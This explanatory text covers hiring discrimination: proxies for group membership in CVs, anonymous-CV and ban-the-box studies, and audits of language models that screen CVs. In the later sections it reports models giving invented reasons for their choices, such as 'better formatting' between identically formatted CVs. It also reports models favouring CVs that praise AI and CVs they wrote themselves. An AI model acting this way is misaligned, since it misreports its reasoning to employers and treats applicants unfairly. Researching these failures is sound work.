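When the employer has only an interview, it relies heavily on what it believes about the group, so Black applicants need a better interview to get the same estimate. With more information about each person, the employer gives the group average less weight, and Black hiring rises slightly. Both groups' hires improve by about the same amount, as they did in the shops.

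If managers had been unfairly marking Black applicants down in interviews, an unbiased test would have increased Black hiring, and if they had been favouring Black applicants, it would have reduced it. Autor and Scarborough simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased tests and interviews. The only one that fitted the data was the one in which neither was biased and white applicants were more productive on average. With interviews biased against Black applicants, for example, an unbiased test should have narrowed the gap between the white and Black shares of hires by 4.1 percentage points, but nothing close to that happened.

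That conclusion depends on treating length of stay as productivity. Before testing began, Black hires stayed an average of 45 days less than white hires, which the simulation treats as a difference in ability. But biased managers or long commutes can also shorten a good worker's stay, so a test and an interview could both predict length of stay accurately and still underrate Black applicants. The hiring result is more reliable, but the company had no record of who applied before it introduced the test, so Autor and Scarborough had to assume that the mix of applicants stayed the same.

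The result also may not apply to other tests. A gap of 0.19 on a personality test is small. A cognitive test with a gap of 0.79 would be much more likely to give a manager a worse view of Black applicants than the interviews had, and under the model, Black hiring could then fall.

### Weighting several measures

Employers that combine measures can change the gap between groups by changing the weights. In 2007, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett applied a method called Pareto weighting to this problem. The method has two goals, high validity and a small gap, and it finds every set of weights that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. The same weights apply to every applicant, so no applicant's score depends on their race.

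Suppose the haulage firm gives every applicant a cognitive test and a structured interview, with weights w₁ and w₂. If the two scores correlate at c, the combined score has

validity = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂c),

and the formula for the combined d is the same with d₁ and d₂ in place of r₁ and r₂. With c = .20, an assumed value, the main options are these. The impact ratio again assumes that 10% of white applicants pass.

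| Weight on test / interview | Validity | Black–white d | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | .31 | .79 | 0.19 |
| 50 / 50 | .47 | .66 | 0.26 |
| 39 / 61 (highest validity) | .48 | .57 | 0.32 |
| 25 / 75 | .47 | .44 | 0.42 |
| 0 / 100 | .42 | .23 | 0.65 |

The first two rows are poor choices whatever the firm cares about, because 39 / 61 gives both a higher validity and a smaller gap. Beyond that point, the firm has to give up some validity to narrow the gap further, but the first steps reduce it only slightly. Moving to 25 / 75 lowers validity by about .01 and raises the ratio from 0.32 to 0.42. Dropping the test lowers validity by about .06, which is roughly half an on-time load per dispatcher per day if the firm hires the top tenth of its applicants.

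With the older validity of .51 for both measures, dropping the cognitive test would lower the combined validity by about .15. In the six-method combination that Sackett and colleagues calculated, the test had the largest weight under the older estimates (.40) but the fourth largest under the new ones (.23). Smaller combinations of these methods that included a cognitive test were on average no more valid than those that did not.

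Before the estimates were revised, employers who wanted a smaller gap often weighted every measure equally or set a very low pass mark on the cognitive test. Both approaches appeared to make predictions less accurate. Under the new estimates, choosing weights only to predict performance already makes the test count for less, so part of the gap closes without any loss of accuracy. The exact weights still depend on uncertain averages.

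Adding measures can also widen the gap. Two measures that each have a d of .50 and correlate at .20 combine, with equal weights, into a score with a d of .65, because the group differences add up while random differences between individuals partly cancel out. Fifteen uncorrelated CV items that each have a validity of .10 would have a combined validity of about .39, as calculated earlier. If each item also had a d of .10, too small to notice in a single item, the combined d would also be about .39. A cut-off that passed 10% of white applicants would then pass fewer than 5% of Black applicants.

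## Which details in an application reveal race, sex, age or disability?

American employers often ask applicants for their race and sex. For *Essential Work*, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied to 15 of the largest US employers of hourly workers, including Walmart and McDonald's, and 13 of the application forms asked for both. Six also asked about disability. Answering was voluntary, and an employer can withhold the answers from the recruiter or program that chooses whom to interview. But withholding them does little to hide an applicant's group, because the rest of the application contains many proxies for it.

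### Names

The best evidence on names comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers invented applications and assign a detail such as the name at random. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They used birth certificates to find names much more common in one racial group, such as Emily or Lakisha, and dropped the few that people in Chicago did not associate with the expected race.

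Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67. Having a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as having eight more years of experience did.

Better CVs, with more experience, fewer employment gaps and extra skills, raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. The noise model, in which employers think Black applicants' CVs are less reliable, would explain this difference but not the pattern across jobs. It predicts smaller racial gaps in callbacks where recruiters can check the facts, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found similar gaps in every occupation and industry they tested. They concluded that no existing theory explained all their results well.

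In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Employers contacted 24% of applicants, and a Black-sounding name lowered the rate by 2.1 percentage points. That is an impact ratio of about 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold. But a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers identified 23 companies that almost certainly discriminated. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

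The gaps varied little with the outside software companies used to run their hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies.

### Dates, addresses, schools and clubs

A graduation year reveals an applicant's age. In the same experiment, high school graduation dates that implied an age over 40 lowered the contact rate by 0.6 percentage points. Removing the year would do little to hide the applicant's age if the CV still listed a first job in 1994.

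An address is evidence of an applicant's race because many neighbourhoods are segregated. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that employers were more likely to call back applicants from richer, better-educated or whiter areas. Living in such an area helped applicants with Black-sounding names no more than those with white-sounding names, so it did not cancel out the effect of the name.

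Some schools, such as women's colleges and historically Black colleges, reveal an applicant's sex or race almost directly. Others mostly reveal social class. Fabris and colleagues note that recruiters favour prestigious universities and extracurricular achievements that correlate with family income. Some South Korean employers that hire "blind" leave out the college's name, the applicant's photograph and the parents' occupations.

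Club memberships can reveal an applicant's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, though employers don't always react to them. Kline and colleagues found no significant penalty for belonging to an LGBTQ club, but this estimate was less precise than their estimate for race.

Few CVs state a disability, although an employment gap may hint at one. Three of the application forms that Rieke and colleagues completed led to questions about why and how often the applicant had left jobs, which could reveal the same information. For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri and colleagues sent about 6,000 applications for accounting jobs. Employers expressed interest 26% less often when the cover letter mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome. Because these letters disclosed the disability, the study doesn't show how accurately employers can guess one from an employment gap.

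### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's attempt to automate CV screening is the best-known case of a program finding proxies for group membership by itself. Dastin (2018) described it in the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on accounts from five people familiar with the project.

An Amazon team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The team trained them on CVs Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models covered about 50,000 terms and scored applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher scores to CVs with verbs more common on male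 engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

A mostly male set of CVs would be enough to explain why Amazon's models marked down the word "women's" if the models looked for resemblance to past applicants. If the training label was instead whether Amazon had hired the applicant, the models would mark the word down only if applicants who used it had been hired less often than others with similar CVs. Reuters did not report which label the team used.

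Amazon edited the models to treat those terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs.

Later accounts sometimes exaggerate the case. Andrews and Bucher write in *Automating Discrimination* that the algorithm "rejected" women who used such words, but Reuters reported only that it gave them lower scores. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. But Amazon said recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

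### Many weak clues

Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men have a certain item on their CVs. If there are equal numbers of men and women, guessing an applicant's sex from that item will be right 60% of the time. With 15 such items, all independent, guessing the sex that most of them point to will be right 79% of the time. This rises to 85% with 25 items and 98% with 101. Real CV items overlap, so reaching the same accuracy takes more of them, but Amazon's models had thousands left after the edits.

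Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how well CVs reveal sex, using 709,000 real CVs sent to eight American IT firms. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, then trained models to tell the men's CVs from the women's. The percentages below show how often a model would give the man the higher "male" score when comparing a randomly chosen man with a randomly chosen woman. Random guessing would score 50%.

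| What the researchers removed | Simple word-based model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | – |
| Names, email addresses and links | 78% | – |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | 75% | – |
| Also hobbies | 75% | 82% |
| Also the 5,000 words most predictive of sex | – | 76% |
| Also the 40,000 words most predictive of sex | – | 54% |

The clues that remained after the first removals included "ballet" and "skincare" for women and "forklift" and "scout" for men. The last two rows probably understate how much information was left, because Parasurama and Sedoc tested the shortened CVs with the model they had already trained. A model retrained on those CVs could have learned to use other words.

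A single CV entry can reveal an applicant's ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added deliberately stereotyped languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to invented CVs for jobs in Singapore. A language model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone. The languages did not help it identify sex, which it inferred as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added. Human readers identified both almost perfectly when they saw all four kinds of detail.

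An employer could delete languages from CVs. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether that would be enough to hide an applicant's cultural background. They wrote 20 CVs for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions of each CV differed only in the final section, and all listed English as the only language. One version of each had no cultural clues. The others described community work, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, at three levels of obviousness.

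Chen and Xiao asked nine language models to name the applicant's background or say that they could not tell. The models identified the intended background in 76% of cases. They were always right with the most obvious clues, but their success with the faintest ranged from 9% to 69%. The 76% therefore depends partly on how many obvious clues the researchers wrote, and it should not be used as an estimate of accuracy on real CVs. The models' suitability scores hardly differed between backgrounds, so a model that can identify a group does not necessarily treat it differently.

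Software that helps people write CVs can add clues to an applicant's sex. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 real but anonymous German job profiles, each with 40 different names, and asked for CVs. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Given one CV written for a male name and one for a female name, a simple word-based model could still tell which was which about 90% of the time for two of the language models, and 75% for a third. Much of the difference came from the language models using the neutral "Fachkraft" (specialist) more often for women, and alternatives such as "Profi" more often for men. CVs written for German and Turkish names showed almost no such difference.

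These applicants had identical profiles, so an employer could not have learned anything about their work from the word "Fachkraft". Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave out their names when asking a model to write a CV.

### What interviews reveal

In an interview, the recruiter can usually see or hear an applicant's sex and approximate age, and often their race. Fabris and colleagues cite studies in which American judges preferred interviewees with standard American accents to those with international ones.

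Software that transcribes speech can transcribe some accents and dialects less accurately than others. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The systems averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved since, but any remaining difference makes scores less reliable for the group with more errors. It may also lower their scores, because a garbled transcript contains fewer of the words that raise a score.

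Shared interests are a less obvious proxy for group membership. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies. More than half ranked "cultural fit" as the most important criterion in interviews, and they often judged it by whether they and the applicant had similar hobbies and experiences. If most interviewers grew up skiing, this favours applicants whose parents could afford it. Structured interviews leave less room for this because shared hobbies earn no points when interviewers score answers to job-related questions.

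Dastin's article mentions that the video-interview company HireVue analysed applicants' facial expressions as well as their speech. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, saying that facial analysis added little to what it could predict from applicants' words. Faces were therefore a weak proxy for performance, though they reveal a lot about race, sex and age.

### Trials of anonymous CVs

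Employers can try to hide a candidate's group from recruiters by removing names and other personal details from CVs, but this backfired in France. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a trial that the French public employment service ran in 2009 and 2010. The service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and randomly chose which vacancies at the 62% that agreed would get anonymous CVs.

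According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to be interviewed when CVs were complete, and 13 points less likely when CVs were anonymous. "Minority" here meant immigrants, their children and residents of deprived neighbourhoods.

One reason is that firms chose whether to join, and those that joined tended to treat minority candidates more favourably than other firms did. Anonymity stopped them from acting on that preference. Behaghel and colleagues also argue that recruiters had been making allowances for weaknesses that were more common in minority candidates' CVs, such as employment gaps, and could no longer do so once the CVs were anonymous.

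In an invented example, half of each group's candidates are strong. In the majority group, 10% of strong candidates and 30% of weak ones have an employment gap. In the minority group, where strong candidates also struggle to find work, the figures are 30% and 40%. A recruiter who knows the group should think a majority candidate with a gap is 75% likely to be weak, and a minority candidate 57% likely. If the groups are equally large and the CVs are anonymous, the best estimate is 64% for both. Anonymity therefore makes minority candidates with gaps look worse than they should and majority candidates with gaps look better.

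Other trials had different results. The Helsinki city government made hiring anonymous for some job titles. In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen and Kiviholma found that this helped applicants with foreign names without affecting how long the hires stayed. Managers who opted in when participation was voluntary differed from the rest, which may explain the contrast with France. *Recruitment* describes an Australian exercise in which public servants shortlisted women and minority candidates slightly more often when they could identify them, so anonymity would have reduced those candidates' chances.

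The results make sense if anonymity weakens any preference the recruiters already had. Anonymity should then help most in organisations that discriminate against a group and would never volunteer for a trial.

Even if anonymous applications reduce discrimination at first, they may only postpone it until the employer meets the candidate, according to IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*. Anonymity can also change who applies. In an online experiment reported in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) found that hiding age and sex led more people who did not fit the stereotype for a coding task to apply for it.

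### Criminal and credit records

Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. The laws are meant to help people with a record, and also Black applicants, who are more likely to have one. But without the question, applicants who have no record lose a chance to say so.

Suppose 10% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants for a job have a criminal record, and the employer wants to avoid hiring people with records. While the application form includes a question about records, a Black applicant without one can say so. Once the question is removed, an employer that guesses from race will put that applicant's chance of having a record at 25%, compared with 10% for a white applicant.

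In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race.

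The effect on employment is less certain. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, found that the laws lowered employment among young Black men without college degrees by 3.4 percentage points. After correcting errors in how that study had recorded the laws, Burton and Wasser found a similar fall in one national survey but no clear effect in a much larger one.

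Credit reports raise the same problem. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson found that Black job seekers became less likely to find work after states restricted employers' use of credit checks. Even if poor credit records are more common in one group, they may harm its members less than an employer's guesses about them.

### Does a detail earn its place?

Since almost any detail carries some group information, an employer that deleted every group proxy would have little left to read. A more workable test compares what a detail adds to predicting performance within groups with what it adds to predicting the group. Let D be the detail, X the other details the employer uses, G the group and L the label. If R² is the share of variation that a model explains, the two quantities are

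performance gain = R²(L | X, G, D) − R²(L | X, G)

group gain = R²(G | X, D) − R²(G | X).

The first calculation already includes the applicant's group, so a detail that only reveals the group does not improve the prediction of performance. A detail should stay if it helps much in predicting performance and little in predicting group, and it should go if the reverse is true.

Suppose the haulage firm has ratings for 200 past dispatchers, 80 of them women, and supervisors rated every woman five loads a day too low. The firm considers three details, one at a time.

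| Detail | Apparent effect on rating, ignoring sex | Effect within each sex | Women among people with it | Women among people without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | −1.6 loads | 0 | 67% | 35% |
| Scheduling certificate | +2.0 loads | +2.0 loads | 40% | 40% |
| Lorry driving licence | +3.0 loads | +1.0 load | 12% | 52% |

An employment gap seems to predict worse work only because more women have one. The certificate predicts better ratings among both men and women and reveals nothing about sex. On these figures, the firm should ignore Morgan's two years out of work and count the certificate in their favor.

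The licence is a harder case because it has some predictive value within each sex, but a model fitted without sex would give it three times the weight it should have. The firm can fit the model with sex included, then ignore sex when scoring applicants and count the licence as one load. If the five-load difference between men and women were real, this would make the predictions less accurate, because the firm would be giving up statistical discrimination by proxy.

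The test can't correct every fault in the label. If supervisors look down on people with employment gaps, gaps will predict lower ratings within each sex and so pass the test. The firm also has ratings only for people it hired, and 200 records are too few to detect small effects. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of five loads, the estimated effect of a gap has a standard error of about one load, so the firm could not distinguish a real drop of one load from no effect. A vendor with records from many employers could detect smaller effects.

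Parasurama and Sedoc came close to running such a test on real CVs. They also trained a model to predict which applicants would get a callback, and removed thousands of the words most predictive of sex. The callback predictions became less accurate only after the score for telling men from women had fallen to about 70%. Much of the information about sex was unnecessary for predicting recruiters' decisions, but testing whether it helps predict job performance would require records of how well the people hired did their jobs.

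## What do language models do when they read CVs?

Language models can score CVs without any record of how past hires performed. An employer or its software vendor writes an instruction called a prompt, adds the job description and an applicant's CV, and asks for an answer in a fixed form. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) told models to act as an HR manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to give the applicant a phone call. With other prompts, the model scores a CV out of 100 or picks the better of two CVs.

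If the haulage firm asks a language model to score the candidates out of 100, it might get 82 for Ellis and 74 for Morgan. The model learned from text that includes job advertisements, careers advice and recruiters' opinions but seldom records how well particular applicants went on to do the job, so its scores reflect general associations about what a good candidate looks like. Careers advice often warns against unexplained gaps, so a model may mark Morgan down for one whether or not people with gaps are worse dispatchers.

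*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) found that several models preferred a CV that expressed trust in AI to a neutral version of the same CV, and that models consistently marked down a version that was sceptical of AI. The effect was small compared with that of real differences in qualifications.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them to hiring. Business secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

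### Why name audits disagree

Most research on these models uses the same method as the correspondence experiments with human employers, which is to change the name on a CV and see whether the result changes.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. If r is the list for a CV and d the list for a job description, the CV's score is their cosine similarity,

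score = (r · d) / (|r| |d|),

which is higher when the two texts have more similar content. Wilson and Caliskan used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, put different names at the top of the CVs, and selected the highest-scoring tenth for each job. White-associated names did significantly better than Black-associated names in 85% of tests, and men's names did better than women's in 52%. White men's names beat Black men's names in every test.

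These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how large the differences were. They also depend on which names the researchers chose. In a large collection of text, the White-associated names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, roughly matching the difference in the groups' populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black-associated names did better in 52% of tests and White-associated names in 22%. Much of the apparent racial preference may therefore have been a preference for common names. Such a preference would still disadvantage minority applicants, because names associated with a minority are usually rarer in real applicant pools too.

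In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, score about 361,000 invented CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. Compared with White men with similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.38 points higher out of 100, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the penalty for Black men would result if it marked six in every 100 of their CVs down by five points.

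A small difference in average scores can still affect who reaches a pass mark. About 35% of the CVs scored 80 or more. With 80 as the pass mark, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely. If the four groups were the same size, the impact ratio for Black men would be about 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold.

VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of their published study, covers four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five favoured women. The summary says in one place that "most" of them penalised Black men and in another that all of them did.

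Gao and colleagues got a different result when they gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applicants each, identical within each pair except for their names. GPT-3.5 accepted only the applicant with the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-associated name in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.1% of the total, about the same as the gap Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black-associated names and four showed no clear gap.

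| Audit | Models | Answer requested | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | None (similarity score) | White names ahead in 85% of tests, but in 22% with equally common names | Men ahead in 52% of tests |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score out of 100 | Black men 0.30 points below White men | Women 0.45 points ahead |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Yes or no | White names ahead by 2.1 percentage points | Men ahead by 1.9 percentage points |
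| Gao and colleagues | Models from 2024 onwards | Yes or no | From no clear gap to Black names ahead by 3.0 percentage points | From no clear gap to women ahead by 5.8 percentage points |

Gao and colleagues think the change came from developers' efforts to train bias out of newer models. That is plausible, but they tested only one older model. A model's age also can't explain why GPT-3.5 favoured women in one study and men in another. The two studies used different CVs and prompts, and the model gave a score in one and a decision in the other.

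An audit that averages over men and women can also miss that a model marks Black men down. In An and colleagues' results, Black women scored 0.16 points above White women, while Black men scored 0.30 points below White men. These differences partly cancel, leaving an average racial gap of only 0.07 points.

Names can change the outcome for individual applicants even when the gap between groups is small. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two applicants different answers in 15% of pairs. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points between groups, but that doesn't help an applicant who was rejected because of a name.

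Changing the question put to a model can reverse the result. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, whether they would hire an applicant and, separately, what they would pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical CVs, but most recommended paying women less. The pay gap, averaged across industries, was under three cents on the dollar. Asking a model to explain its decision made it 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so a change to the prompt can affect its hiring decisions more than the applicant's sex does.

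A large standardised difference between groups can come from a small gap in scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found some differences with a d above 2, which would be enormous in a test of people. Part of the reason is that a model may give nearly every copy of a CV the same score, which makes the standard deviation small. If one group's copies average 85 and another's average 84, with a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 2 although the gap is only one point.

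### What happens when ties are forbidden

Chen and Xiao used their Sydney CVs to show that an audit's format can create a gap between groups' selection rates. When a model had to choose between two of the CVs, the selection rate for candidates with other cultural backgrounds was as low as 0.39 times the rate for Anglo candidates, which looks like severe adverse impact. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared. Models forced to choose overwhelmingly picked whichever CV came first.

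Castleman and colleagues also forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants. Several chose White men least often, while GPT-5 chose all groups at nearly equal rates.

Forced choices arise in real hiring as well as in laboratory experiments. Suppose the haulage firm has 20 interview places and a model gives 60 applicants its top score. If the firm asks the model to choose among the 60, the order of the CVs and the applicants' names could decide who gets an interview. Drawing lots would avoid this without making the selection less accurate, as long as the model really had no basis for preferring anyone.

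### Can models recognise the better CV?

A model could treat every group alike and still choose badly. To test how well models choose, Castleman and colleagues made pairs of CVs in which one was designed to be better qualified. They took 186 job descriptions from Greenhouse and listed each job's required and preferred qualifications. A language model then wrote a basic CV with exactly the required qualifications, a weaker version with one to three of them removed, and a stronger version with one to three preferred ones added.

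One CV is better than another if it lists every relevant qualification the other does and at least one more. Nine models had to pick the better CV from a pair or label the two equal. The table shows how often six of them picked correctly, averaged over CVs written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
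| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 82% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 72% | 82% |

For most models, more than 90% of the errors came from choosing neither CV, so the weaker models' low figures do not mean that they guessed. Llama 3.3 70B seldom picked the worse CV, but it often called the pair equal when only one qualification separated them.

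Other pairs of CVs had the same qualifications in different words, plus a name, award or membership suggesting the applicant's race and sex, so the right answer was to rate the applicants as equal. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Models sometimes described two applicants as equally qualified and then chose one for an invented reason, such as "better formatting" when both CVs were formatted the same way.

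The models' accuracy was an average of nine percentage points lower on real CVs, which Castleman and colleagues took from a Reddit forum and altered in the same way. The newest models in the test date from 2025. Stronger ones have since replaced them and would probably make fewer mistakes.

Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" to mean how well a model finds the qualifications that an advertisement asks for, not how well its choices correlate with job performance. If the advertisement asks for nine years of experience, a model passes by preferring the applicant who has them, although years of experience have a validity of only .07 for predicting job performance. The test also doesn't show whether a model would choose well between Ellis and Morgan, because Ellis has more experience and Morgan has a degree and a certificate, so neither has everything the other has.

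### Same facts, different wording

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much a model's decisions depend on presentation. They invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each CV. The original used bullet points. Of the other four, one was padded, one had paragraphs instead of bullets, one was polished as an AI writing tool would do it, and one had its layout scrambled, as sometimes happens when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that had lost or gained any relevant facts.

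Six small open models scored each CV separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of applicants for the same job. Rewriting the CVs changed 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger applicant the higher score 78% of the time, but 30% of its comparisons changed. Chen and Xiao counted a move from a tie to a preference as a change, so not every change put the other applicant ahead.

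Rewriting the CVs changed the results of simple keyword matching in only 4% to 5% of comparisons, because the rewritten versions kept most of the key phrases. However, keyword matching was no better than chance at identifying the stronger applicant.

The models in this study had at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest commercial models may give steadier scores. Castleman and colleagues got similar results with three different prompts, which suggests that the better models aren't sensitive to every change of wording. Still, an employer can easily check its own tool by rewriting a few dozen CVs and scoring them again.

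### Why a cheap signal is a weak one

Presentation used to carry some information about the applicant. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for small projects with a price and a short written proposal. The researchers used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it addressed the particular job.

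Before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, employers valued tailored proposals highly. Raising a proposal's mark by one standard deviation, about three points, improved a freelancer's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value these proposals, because among freelancers who got the job, those with marks three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star review.

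Writing a good proposal took less than two minutes on average, but freelancers who had read the job post carefully wrote more relevant proposals and also tended to do the work well. In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that wrote a proposal at the click of a button. In the period Galdin and Silbert examined after March 2024, the average mark for proposals had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and those written with the tool averaged 11.9. Marks no longer predicted five-star reviews. The time a freelancer spent on an application still did, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the text.

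The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why it matters how hard a signal is to send. A signal is informative if suitable applicants find it worth sending and unsuitable ones mostly don't. Suppose 60 of the haulage firm's 200 applicants would suit the dispatch job. If a tailored letter takes an hour to write, most of the 60 write one, but few of the others do. Nearly everyone writes one if it takes a minute.

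| | Suitable applicants who write one | Unsuitable applicants who write one | Share of letter writers who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter takes an hour | 48 of 60 | 28 of 140 | 63% |
| A letter takes a minute | 57 of 60 | 133 of 140 | 30% |

In the second row, a letter doesn't help the firm identify suitable applicants, because 30% of all applicants are suitable anyway. The letters may be better written than before, and they can still differ from one another. On Freelancer.com, the spread of marks widened, but the differences between proposals stopped reflecting differences between the people who sent them.

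Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing this signal by simulating the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers won 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth won 14% more. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they did badly when employers had little to compare except prices. These figures are simulated, not observed, and assume that the signal disappears completely.

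In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, latest version November 2026), Cui, Dias and Ye studied what happened after the platform introduced the writing tool. They measured tailoring by counting overlapping keywords. The tool helped weaker writers most, which narrowed the differences between letters. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. Employers with recent hiring experience adjusted more.

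Employers relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the platform. The correlation between reputation and getting a reply rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many freelancers completed, or what they earned. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because the data end five months after the tool arrived, and the total number of hires can stay the same while more able freelancers lose jobs to less able ones.

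The shift towards reputation favours established workers over newcomers. If something similar happens with ordinary CVs, employers may put more weight on entries that are hard to invent, such as job titles and dates. This would help Ellis and hurt Morgan. The loss may be smaller in ordinary hiring, where employers can interview applicants before choosing.

### Do models prefer AI-written applications?

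If an employer uses a language model to screen CVs, applicants may gain from using the same model to write theirs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models rewrite 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI tools became common. When the models then judged the CVs, most strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the content. They preferred their own versions to those of other models less consistently.

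In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for CVs it had written by 17% to 63%.

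*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 applicants to each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, letters by the most favoured model gained 0.45 points on average and those by the least favoured lost 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. By comparison, the gap between strongly and moderately suitable applicants was about 2.25 points when the models saw only the CV.

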